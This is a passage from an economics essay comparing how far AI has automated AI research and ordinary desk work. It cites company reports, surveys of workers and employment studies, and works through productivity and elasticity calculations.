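A more open-ended trial tested how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for $18,000, or about $22 an hour. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

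AI's main weakness is still choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because the test only included cases where the researcher had chosen poorly.

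All of these results come from a company describing its own product. They show AI doing a large part of some researchers' work, but not replacing the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do at the same cost as people from research that it has actually taken over. Slow adoption or regulation can delay AI from taking over that research for years.

Laboratory science is further from being automated, because although an AI can suggest a hundred new compounds in an afternoon, somebody still has to make and test them. Erdil and Barnett's task lists are most convincing for this kind of work.

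### What AI does in other work

People first used Claude for relatively skilled tasks. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that the tasks people brought to Claude required more education than the average task in the economy. Anthropic's March report found that the average conversation on its website had shifted towards slightly lower-paid work. In the June report, computer and mathematical work made up roughly 30% of Claude use, compared with 4% of American jobs.

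Progress in coding supports both sides of the argument over whether AI will take over research or ordinary work first. Writing software is part of research at an AI company, but most programmers aren't researchers, and at a bank it is ordinary work.

In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) calculated how much of each job people already do with Claude, giving more weight to tasks that Claude does by itself. Programmers came first at 75%, followed by customer service staff, and data entry clerks were at 67%. These are the kind of routine desk jobs that Erdil and Barnett had in mind. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, had jobs with no measurable use of Claude.

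Claude's users aren't typical workers, so surveys give a better idea of AI use across the economy. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), workers most often reported using AI to look things up, write, generate ideas and summarise, and fewer reported using it for coding.

AI seldom does a whole task. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 workers about ten common tasks. Of those who design software, 57% used AI for it, but only 10% had AI do all or nearly all of the work. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% did. One worker in five said AI now did something they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. About one in six of the tasks done with AI took longer than before.

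The effect on employment is small or hard to detect. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, and their method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Young people did become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this was only just statistically significant. Frank and colleagues found that conditions in exposed occupations had begun to worsen before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have caused the start of the decline.

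AI has entered desk-based tasks inside and outside research at roughly the same time, and has gone furthest in software. Physical work has changed much less, whether in a laboratory or a kitchen. The record so far therefore doesn't support a simple order between research and other work. Erdil and Barnett's prediction about *fully* replacing researchers is still open, because AI has fully replaced neither researchers nor a large share of other workers.

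Their prediction that highly visible disruption would come before research sped up greatly looks less certain. AI companies were reporting large gains in their own research while unemployment among workers exposed to AI had barely changed. Research can also speed up a lot without being fully automated, as Benjamin Jones's model implies.

### Why this doesn't measure either elasticity

To estimate an elasticity, we need to know how much an input grew and how much output grew as a result. The share of code or tasks that AI handles measures neither.

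Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, the increase implies that researchers' effective output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. The estimate depends heavily on how much of research is coding. If coding is a third of the work and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research tasks is 1, eight times as much coding doubles research labour (8^(1/3) = 2). If coding is a fifth of the work, the gain is about 50%.

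Even a reliable figure for research labour would not show whether that labour caused the progress, because AI companies have also been buying more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models as researchers. They ask companies to publish this, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. Any effect on the wider economy would take longer still to appear, because new ideas raise output over decades.

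AI's contribution to production labour is still small. About a third of the workers in the Census Bureau's survey who had used AI said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. Suppose half of all workers use AI, a third of those save an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, and the rest save nothing. If they spend the saved time working, effective labour rises by about 0.6%. With an elasticity of 0.6, output rises by less than 0.4%.

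A gain of that size would be very hard to detect in national statistics, because TFP growth varies a lot from year to year. According to Epoch AI, the statistics have also understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the United States.

AI's most visible effect on GDP so far comes from investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking, which rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026. This spending counts towards GDP when companies install the chips, whether they later use them for accounting, for research or not at all.
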